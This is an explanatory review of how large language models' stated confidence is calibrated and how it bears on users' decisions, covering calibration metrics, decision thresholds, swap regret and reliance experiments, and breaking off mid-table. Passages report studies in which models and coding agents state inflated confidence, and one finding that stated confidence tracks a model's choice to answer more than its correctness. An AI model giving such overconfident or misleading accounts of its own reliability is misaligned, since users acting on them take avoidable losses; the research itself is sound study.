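# Measuring AI calibration by what users do

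## What calibration is and why users' decisions are measured

A large language model is a program that learns from text and answers questions in ordinary language. Some of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often read just like the right ones. A partial remedy is to have the model attach a probability to each answer, or a hedging phrase such as "I think it might be". A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example, in which about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

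Calibration matters mostly because people will read a model's answers and then take a medicine, merge code or file a tax return. But checking calibration takes only a model and an answer key, and nobody has to read the answers. Action-based calibration is the degree to which users' decisions to act on answers follow how often those answers are right, given how serious errors would be for the users. A model can score well against the answer key and still have poor action-based calibration.

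### Measuring calibration

Confidence can take any value, so no finite sample gives an accuracy for each exact value. Evaluators instead sort the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
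|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 1 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3 |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 69% | | 9 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. Here the 50% group is a little above it (underconfidence) and the other two are below it (overconfidence). Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size. For the table, ECE is 9 percentage points, or 0.09.

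ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This model's confidence averages 76% and its accuracy is 69%, so overall it is overconfident by only 7 points. Underconfidence in the 50% group offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE also changes with the number of bins, which is one reason ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) preferred another score in *ConfidenceBench*.

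*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates a worse problem with a model that gives every answer the same confidence. If all 100 answers above were given 69% confidence, ECE would fall to zero, but the user could no longer tell a likely answer from a doubtful one. The model would have lost its discrimination, which is usually measured by the AUC (also AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting ties as half, the model in the table scores about 0.64 and the constant version exactly 0.5.

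The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It responds to both faults. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. In the table, the miscalibrated model scores 0.210, slightly better than the perfectly calibrated constant model's 0.214.

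### From the model's probabilities to the user's decision

Three links connect a model to a decision, and each can fail while the others hold.

The first runs from the facts to the model's internal probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question the probability it gives to "B" is a rough measure of how strongly it favours B. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, which OpenAI published in September 2025, models that have only learned to predict text are often calibrated in this sense, but the later training that turns them into assistants can make them less so.

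Next, the internal probabilities have to reach the text, which is all that most users see. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. (The figures are history by now, but they show what a break at this point looks like.)

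Finally, the user reads the text, forms a belief about it, and acts or doesn't. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about an answer's reliability is lost between the model and the user. Their 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, so the gap may have changed.

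Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the trials in which the two agreed. Participants' estimates improved in both calibration and discrimination. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices did not get more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better alone. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. So people can judge a model's reliability more accurately and still do no better, if they have no good alternative to its answer.

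An invented example shows how much a user's decisions can cost. A self-employed woman asks a perfectly calibrated model about 100 possible tax deductions, and it recommends claiming all of them. It is 90% confident in 50 of the recommendations, and 45 of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other 50, and 30 of those are right. A correct claim saves her $100 and a wrong one costs her $300, so claiming a deduction saves her money on average only if the recommendation is more than 75% likely to be right. This 75% is her decision threshold.

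- If she claims only the 90% deductions, she gains 45 × $100 − 5 × $300 = $3,000.
- If she skims past the percentages and claims everything, she gains 75 × $100 − 25 × $300 = $0.
- If she distrusts chatbots and claims nothing, she also gains $0.

The model's ECE is zero in every case.

Conversely, a miscalibrated model can be harmless or harmful, depending on the user. Suppose the model inflates its confidence to 99% and 80%, which gives it an ECE of 0.145. A user who has learned from experience to disregard the 80% answers still makes her $3,000, but a newcomer who takes 80% at face value claims everything and makes nothing.

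### Reliance, trust and "behavioral calibration"

Reliance means acting on the model's answer. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, takes this distinction from Lee and See and warns that studies risk measuring one and drawing conclusions about the other. Trust does not always predict reliance. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at mathematics but relied on it anyway, because at two in the morning they had no one else to ask. They trusted human experts highly but relied on them little. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that saving time and effort also affects reliance, so a survey of how people feel about a chatbot is weak evidence about what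 they do with it.

Overreliance is acting on answers more often than would serve the user best, and underreliance is acting on them less often. The woman who claims every deduction overrelies and the one who claims none underrelies, at a cost of $3,000 each. Ibrahim and colleagues count accepting incorrect outputs as overreliance. That definition is natural but slightly awkward here, because someone who claims exactly the 50 deductions at 90% accepts five wrong answers even though she has made the best decisions open to her. Counting how often people follow a model is not enough either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures in this field, notes that such a count does not show whether the advice they followed was correct.

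*Why language models hallucinate* uses a similar term, "behavioral calibration", for a model's own choice between answering and replying "I don't know", rather than for users' decisions. The prompt sets a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three times what a correct one earns, the same ratio as in the tax example. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to meet this standard, and their error rate falls as the threshold rises.

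That is useful, but the model makes the decision. Evaluators can run the whole test without a human reader, and the threshold fits a particular user only if somebody has put that user's stakes into the prompt. Otherwise, the model applies its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, with no instruction about thresholds, abstained half the time when its calibrated internal confidence was around 77%, which happens to be very close to the threshold that would suit the taxpayer.

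### How well stated confidence tracks correctness now

The confidence that 2025 and 2026 models state in their answers is informative but too high on average, and it varies a great deal by model and task.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Like people in earlier research, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The study also included a test whose difficulty could be varied exactly. It asked models to guess a person's age at death and to give the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. On the hardest version, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Overconfidence on hard questions is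 unfortunate for users, because those are presumably the questions where they most need a warning.

The best recent models do much better on short questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer scored about the same, 0.105, but one person is a weak baseline. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and higher values for the other models.

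Newer models still differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions, three times each, from folders of financial documents. When a folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put every answer in the top confidence band, with an average confidence of 98%, but was right 83% of the time. For answers in its top band, Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 94% confidence and was right 95% of the time. The test is small. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader's errors were mostly correct answers marked wrong, so the overconfidence is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

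Models' calibration on very hard questions has improved but still has room to improve. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the first models tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. (The error measure is similar to ECE but gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.) After a September 2026 update to the leaderboard, the top entry had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39, and the runner-up had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20.

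Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, look worse. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents review finished patches on 100 software tasks and estimate the chance that each patch worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
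| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A simple statistical correction reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to 0.01. But this kind of correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.58. An engineer with the corrected numbers would know that about a third of the patches work but have very little idea which. This is the constant-confidence problem in a real system. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) found that newer agents still overestimate their own scores on average, and that more information reduces this overconfidence while more reasoning hardly changes it.

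*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) offers a partial explanation for why stated confidence is such an uneven guide to correctness. In the study, a model answered a question and reported its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Across eight models, reported confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUC. Internal token probabilities showed no such difference.

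If a model withholds answers when its confidence is low, confidence will predict the withholding better than it predicts the truth, even if it is only a noisy estimate of the truth. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that do not reason at length before answering, by removing the part of reported confidence that overlaps with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model later withheld its answer (median AUC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49). This is hard to explain if confidence is only a noisy estimate of the truth, provided that token probabilities are a decent proxy for the model's evidence. They are a poorer proxy in the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

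Kumaran still considers stated confidence somewhat informative, since it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But a user who reads "95%" is partly learning how likely the model was to give the answer rather than withhold it, and could easily mistake that for evidence that the answer is true.

### The question about decisions

The question is whether expressed confidence changes users' decisions as much as the accuracy of the answers warrants, and no more. A rise in confidence from 60% to 90% should change the taxpayer's decision, but not the decision of someone who gains from acting on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A study that finds people follow confident answers more often therefore shows that confidence influences them, but not that they decide well.

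The evidence comes from four kinds of work. Decision theory can show what a calibrated forecast guarantees to a person who takes it at face value, but not whether anyone does. In randomized experiments, researchers know which answers are right and vary the percentage, the hedging phrase, the stakes or the user's past experience with the model, though the stakes are usually small. In records of real conversations, the stakes are the user's own, but the record often ends before she acts, and nobody may have checked whether the answer was right. Training experiments reward a model for the forecasts or decisions that readers make from its text, and then test whether new readers do better.

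## What calibrated forecasts guarantee to people who act on them

Suppose a model is calibrated, and a user takes each probability at face value and chooses the action that would be best if it were correct. On average, she will do at least as well as she would by interpreting the probabilities any other way. This guarantee holds only if she works out the best action correctly and has no other information.

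### When acting on an answer pays

The taxpayer's 75% threshold comes from a general formula. Suppose a user gains G by acting on a right answer, loses L by acting on a wrong one, and gets zero if she doesn't act. If the answer is right with probability p, acting earns her pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero exactly when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = $100 and L = $300, the threshold is 300/400, or 75%. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer about a drug interaction does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%.

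Holding back can also have consequences. For example, an untreated illness may get worse. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) derives the threshold for this more general case. The threshold has the same form, as long as G and L are both measured relative to the outcome of holding back.

A single user does best if she always acts on answers whose probability of being right is above her threshold and never acts on those below it. Acting on 70% of the answers that are 70% likely to be right is therefore a mistake. If p = 0.7 and G = L = 1, acting every time earns her 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per question on average. Acting on a random 70% of the questions earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, because the answers she skips are just as likely to be right as the ones she accepts.

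Users should follow answers as often as the answers are right only if the users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In that case, 70% of users have thresholds below 70%, so 70% of them should act on a 70% answer. If everybody's threshold is 50%, everybody should act on it. An experiment in which people follow 70% answers 70% of the time could therefore show ideal or quite wasteful behaviour, depending on the stakes.

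Acting earns (G + L)(p − t) on average, where t is the threshold. A wrong choice therefore costs an average of G + L times the distance between p and t, so mistakes near the threshold cost little. For the taxpayer, claiming a deduction forecast at 60% costs $400 × 0.15 = $60 on average, and so does passing up one forecast at 90%.

### Quality and value in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have worked on this problem for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces their basic tool, the cost-loss model, to a 1922 paper by Ångström. In this model, a user can pay C to protect herself against bad weather, or go unprotected and lose D if it comes. Protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather is above C/D, her cost-loss ratio. This is equivalent to the threshold rule, because going unprotected means relying on good weather. Compared with buying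 protection, it saves her C if the weather is good and loses her D − C if it is bad, so she needs good weather to be more than 1 − C/D likely. A person deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer faces much the same choice, if checking reliably catches errors.

A yes-or-no forecast applies one threshold to everybody. Richardson studied five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. With a yes-or-no forecast, users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have brought, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing over knowing how often it usually rains. Probabilities from the centre's ensemble, which runs many simulations, served all users better when each applied their own threshold, though some of that gain presumably came from the ensemble's extra information. The meteorologist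 Wilks argues that probabilities are essential for separating the forecaster's job from the decision maker's, and a chatbot that answers without any sign of its confidence takes over part of the decision maker's job.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or the benefit people get by using it. ECE and the Brier score measure quality, while action-based calibration concerns value. Murphy warns that the two are related nonlinearly, and that value may even fall as quality rises when quality is measured by a single number.

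*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the forecaster with the better Brier score leaves a user worse off. Put in terms of rain, suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says either 0% or 100%, is right on 80% of days, and has a better score of 0.20. If a user prepares for rain, she gains 0.9 when it rains and loses 0.1 when it doesn't. If she doesn't prepare, she loses 0.9 when it rains and gains 0.1 when it doesn't. She therefore prepares whenever the forecast is above 10%. With the first forecaster, she prepares every day and earns an average of 0.4 a day. With the second, she doesn't prepare when the forecast is 0%, but it rains on a fifth of those days, so she averages only 0.3.

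Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain a 1966 result of Murphy's: the Brier skill score, which is the Brier score measured against a simple baseline, equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Anyone who ranks models by Brier score in effect assumes such users, but real users may be different. In the few studies Richardson found, the ratio was 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users go unprotected only when they are at least 87.5% sure of good weather, so calibration matters to them at forecasts like 97% and hardly at all near 55%.

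### Best response and swap regret

A user's best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if the stated probability is true. To judge how well best responding served her, one can look back over her record and ask what she would have gained from a consistent change, such as leaving the umbrella at home on all the days when she took it. The largest such gain is her swap regret:

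swap regret = max over σ of the average of [U(σ(a), y) − U(a, y)].

Here a is the user's action, y is the outcome, U is her payoff, and σ is any rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it unchanged. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) contrasts swap regret with external regret, an easier test that compares her record only with taking the same action every time.

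Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that calibration and swap regret are closely linked. As Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the result in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, forecasts are calibrated if and only if no decision maker who best responds to them has any swap regret, whatever her payoffs.

If it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, then the best action for an 80% chance of rain is also the best single action for those days taken together. The same is true of every other calibrated forecast, so replacing the action taken at any forecast with a different one wouldn't help.

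Conversely, miscalibrated forecasts leave at least one user with swap regret. Suppose it rains on only 60% of the days with an 80% forecast. Consider a user who names a number a and receives a payoff of 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Her best response to a forecast is to repeat it. If she had said 60% whenever she said 80%, her payoff on those days would have been higher by an average of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

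Most users choose among only a few actions, so many forecasting errors do them no harm. For example, someone might carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, scoring 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. If it rains on 60% of the days with an 80% forecast, she is still right to take the umbrella, so the 20-point error doesn't lower her score. If it rains on only 40% of those days, taking the umbrella is right 40% of the time and leaving it would be right 60% of the time, so following the forecast lowers her score by an average of 0.2 a day. The error matters to her only if the forecast and the true rate are on opposite sides of her 50% threshold.

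That also means a tiny calibration error can lead to very bad decisions. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, imagine a forecaster who says 50.01% on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day, with equal numbers of each. Every forecast is within 0.01 points of 50%, and forecasting 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated. If an evaluator put both forecasts in the same bin, ECE would be zero, but the umbrella carrier would still make the wrong choice every day.

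The guarantee is also relative to the forecasts she gets. If the tax model gave every deduction 75% confidence, the taxpayer would have no swap regret, but she would make no money either. (A forecaster with an interest in her choice could blur its forecasts in this way on purpose.)

### Measuring miscalibration by what it costs

ECE depends on the size of the errors and takes no account of anyone's threshold. Several measures start from the users' losses instead.

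Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for only as much calibration as a given set of users needs. One of their test cases is a model that looks at a skin lesion and gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. Full calibration would require that, among all the images given the same list of probabilities, the diagnoses occur at those rates. The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of diagnoses, so checking this takes far too much data. Their alternative, decision calibration, requires that

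E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p̂))]

for every loss function ℓ and decision rule δ in the set. On the left is the average loss a user would calculate from the predicted probabilities p̂, with the outcome ŷ drawn from them. On the right is the average loss she actually suffers, with the real outcome y. If the two sides agree, no user in the set can do better by borrowing a decision rule suited to another user's losses. Each can also work out her average loss in advance, which helps a hospital that never learns what became of some of its patients.

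Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration, meaning calibrated confidence in the top answer, is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept that answer or say "I don't know". These users lose 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for abstaining. The taxpayer fits this description fairly well, but a doctor who reads "70% benign mole" and has several treatments to choose from does not, because she needs to know whether the other 30% is melanoma or something harmless.

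If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

Kleinberg and colleagues designed U-calibration for a forecaster who knows nothing about the users. The U-calibration error is the most that any user with payoffs between −1 and 1 loses by best responding to the forecasts instead of to the overall average rate. In their rain example, the user with the 10% threshold loses 0.1 a day this way. They prove that no user's loss is more than four times the calibration error, so good calibration limits every user's loss. But a low U-calibration error doesn't guarantee good calibration, because the overall average is easy to match. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision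 Making*, give the example of a forecaster who says 25% on every day that turns out dry and 75% on every day that turns out rainy. Nobody does worse with these forecasts than with a constant 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. Yet a user with an 80% threshold never takes an umbrella and gets wet every time it rains, even though it always rains when the forecast is 75%.

Hu and Wu therefore compare the forecasts with a corrected version, in which each forecast is replaced by the rate at which the event occurred when that forecast was given. Their Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 would gain from this correction. CDL is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

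Comparing a user's earnings with what she would have made using corrected forecasts can also reveal a loss that her swap regret misses. The newcomer who took the overconfident tax model at face value claimed every deduction and made nothing. Her swap regret is zero because she would also have made nothing by claiming none of them. With corrected percentages, she would have claimed only half the deductions and made $3,000. The theorem about swap regret still holds because it covers every possible user, and someone with finer choices than hers would have swap regret.

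ECE still limits how much users can lose from miscalibration. Hu and Wu show that ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE. The overconfident tax model has an ECE of 0.145, so its CDL is between about 0.02 and 0.29. The newcomer lost $30 per deduction, or 0.075 of the $400 between her best and worst outcomes, well below the upper limit. But the range is wide, and users of two models with the same ECE can lose very different amounts.

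### Estimating the cost from a finite sample

An evaluator sees only a sample of a model's answers. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) ask for a measure that is both "actionable" and "testable". A measure is actionable if a low value protects people who act on the forecasts, and testable if a reasonable sample is enough to estimate it.

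No calibration measure can both bound the swap regret of every exact best responder and approach zero on large samples from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Bairaktari and colleagues proved this in 2026 with a simple example. A perfectly calibrated forecaster issues probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, to unlimited decimal places, so every forecast in a sample appears just once and is followed by either rain or no rain. Suppose a user has to name a number and repeats the forecast. In hindsight, she could have swapped each number for exactly what happened, and her swap regret in the sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample is. A measure that bounds the swap regret of every best responder must therefore also be at least 1/9 on these samples, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

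This is a serious problem for a model's internal token probabilities, which almost never repeat exactly. It should be much milder for stated confidence, because a model that repeatedly says 80%, 90% or 95% soon has many answers at each level. Rossellini and colleagues similarly found that ECE is testable only for models whose outputs stay constant over whole ranges of inputs.

One escape is to consider fewer mistakes. Rossellini and colleagues' own measure, cutoff calibration error, covers only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. Bairaktari and colleagues keep every possible correction and change the user's behaviour instead. Under their Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), she rounds the forecast before she best responds:

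1. She takes a grid of multiples of 1/m, where m is a power of 2. A larger SCDL means a coarser grid.
2. She rounds the forecast up or down at random to a neighbouring grid point, with odds that keep its average unchanged.
3. She takes the best action for the rounded number.

If SCDL is 0.1, m is 16. A 72% forecast then falls between the grid points 68.75% and 75%, and she rounds it up with probability 0.52. If her threshold is 70%, she acts on that forecast about half the time, and she would always act on a 76% forecast. Her probability of acting now rises gradually over a short range around her threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1, and mistakes in that range do little harm anyway. Because many forecasts now share a grid point, a rule chosen in hindsight can no longer fit each outcome separately, and the impossibility result no longer applies.

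In return, her swap regret is at most 2 × SCDL + 2/m. With these numbers the limit is 0.325, nearly a third of her payoff range per decision, so the guarantee is weak in practice unless SCDL is very small. The statistical advantage over binned ECE is clearer. Ignoring logarithms, the estimation error of SCDL shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which is the best rate any such measure can achieve, while that of binned ECE shrinks with the cube root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as much data with SCDL and 1,000 times with binned ECE. In experiments, SCDL also kept tracking swap regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts, but cutoff calibration error didn't. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a different measure, rankECE, with the same two aims.

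### Users who do not best respond

All of this describes the value of the forecasts to someone who uses them perfectly. *What is the true value of forecasts?* objects that the traditional models assume "statistically sophisticated, hyperrational decision makers" and don't show how much real users benefit. Language models add another difficulty because a phrase like "I think it might be" gives no probability, so the reader has to supply one.

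Some departures from ideal behavior are easy to allow for. For forecasts with more than two dimensions, Roth and Shi assume that users respond smoothly, meaning they choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. Such users make most of their mistakes near the threshold where they would switch actions, and a mistake there does little harm.

Users who ignore the forecast altogether are a bigger problem. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate q to the cost-loss model, which is the fraction of warnings that people heed. If q is fixed, the best threshold for issuing a warning in their model is still the cost-loss ratio. If people heed a smaller fraction of warnings when they get more of them, the best threshold is higher, because each extra warning makes people less likely to heed the others. A forecaster who wants to help such users has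 to consider how they respond to warnings as well as the probabilities. Users would presumably also heed a chatbot's caveats less if it attached one to everything.

### Users who know something else

The other condition, that the user has nothing else to go on, fails more often than it might seem, because she usually knows at least what her question is about. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer on a test with equal numbers of arithmetic and local tax law questions, and gets 95% of the arithmetic and 65% of the tax law right. It is perfectly calibrated at 80% over the whole test. But the taxpayer asks only about tax law. She acts on the answers because 80% is above her 75% threshold, and her average result per claim is 0.65 × $100 − 0.35 × $300 = −$40. Zhao and colleagues warn that their own guarantee also holds only on average over a population, not for individual decisions.

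Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider a decision maker, such as a doctor, who forms her own opinion before she sees the model's confidence, partly from information the model lacks. They call her rational if greater confidence, whether hers or the model's, never makes her less likely to treat. They prove that in some cases every decision rule that meets this condition falls short of the best possible decisions, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a sensible guide.

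The table adds numbers to the smallest example in their proof, each giving the true chance that treatment will help. The six filled cells are equally common, and treatment is worthwhile when that chance is above 50%.

| Doctor's own confidence | Model says 40% | Model says 50% | Model says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each column's average equals the model's forecast, so the model is calibrated. The rows average 20%, 50% and 60%, so the doctor's confidence is informative too. But when the forecast is 50%, she should treat if her confidence is medium and not treat if it is high. No rational doctor, in the paper's sense, would do that. Her best rational strategy is to treat whenever her confidence is high, and also when it is medium and the forecast is 50%. She then makes the right choice for 70% of patients, although 80%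 was possible. Using only the forecast or only her own confidence, she would be right for 60%.

The model is calibrated on average across doctors' opinions, but not for each opinion separately. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model human-aligned if the true chance never falls as the model's or the human's confidence rises, and prove that a rational decision maker can then decide optimally. One way to align a model this way is to calibrate it separately at each level of the human's confidence. In the table, the model would replace its 50% with 80% for the moderately confident doctor and 20% for the highly confident one. It would need the doctor's opinion as an input before giving its own confidence.

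The table is artificial, and the proof shows only that such cases exist. To see whether they matter in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgments by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes from census data. As the theory assumes, people's confidence rose with the model's, whatever they had thought before. People with the model's advice did better than people without it on all four tasks. They did better than the model alone only on the cities task, where the model was closest to human-aligned.

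That fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also ask for caution, since they never compared aligned and misaligned confidence on the same task. The other results fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst on the census task, yet people with advice nearly matched the model there, with an AUC of 0.799 against its 0.800. Alignment was much better on the paintings, but people with advice had an AUC of 0.820 against the model's 0.867.

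## How experiments measure reliance on AI advice

In a typical reliance experiment, participants answer questions with advice from an AI, and researchers count how often they follow it. The same behaviour can count as overreliance on one measure and underreliance on another. A participant can also follow the advice exactly as often as she should and still do worse than if she had always followed it.

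### Counting how often people follow advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's / all answers.

Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and her first answer matches the AI's on 70 of them. On the other 30 she switches to the AI's answer 12 times. Her agreement rate is 82%, which looks like heavy reliance, but she would have given 70 of those 82 answers anyway. The switching rate leaves them out:

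switching rate = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the first answer differed from it.

Hers is 12/30, or 40%.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

Someone who guesses that a painting is 100 years old, gets 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess.

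None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Most studies therefore also report the accuracy of the final decisions, including 16 of the 22 that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed. But a rise in accuracy doesn't show whether people picked out the good advice or just deferred to an adviser more accurate than they were.

Surveys can't replace counting how often people agree with an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice.

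### Recording the user's own answer first

The switching rate and the weight of advice both require participants to give a first answer before they see the advice. Psychologists developed this design to study human advisers, and it is now standard. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used it and 4 showed the advice along with the question (some did both).

If a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's advice, a researcher can still count how often their final answers match the AI's when it is right and when it is wrong, but can't tell whether the advice caused the match. If a doctor and an AI both miss a tumour, the doctor may have relied on the AI or may have missed it unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

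Asking participants to answer before they see the advice makes an experiment somewhat less realistic. People who have just committed to an answer may think harder about the question, or defend their answer more stubbornly, than people who see the advice at once. People also often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, so their first answer in an experiment would be a forced guess. One compromise is to have participants answer all the questions alone in one round and again with advice in a later round.

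### Rightly accepting and rightly rejecting advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, sort the disagreements by who was right. They measure two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

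A person who always picks the right side scores 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who never switches has a perfect RSR and someone who always switches has a perfect RAIR. On yes-or-no questions, someone who switches at random 30% of the time has an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone whose switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right, so only a sum above 100% suggests that a person can tell right advice from wrong.

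Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on half of them.

| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
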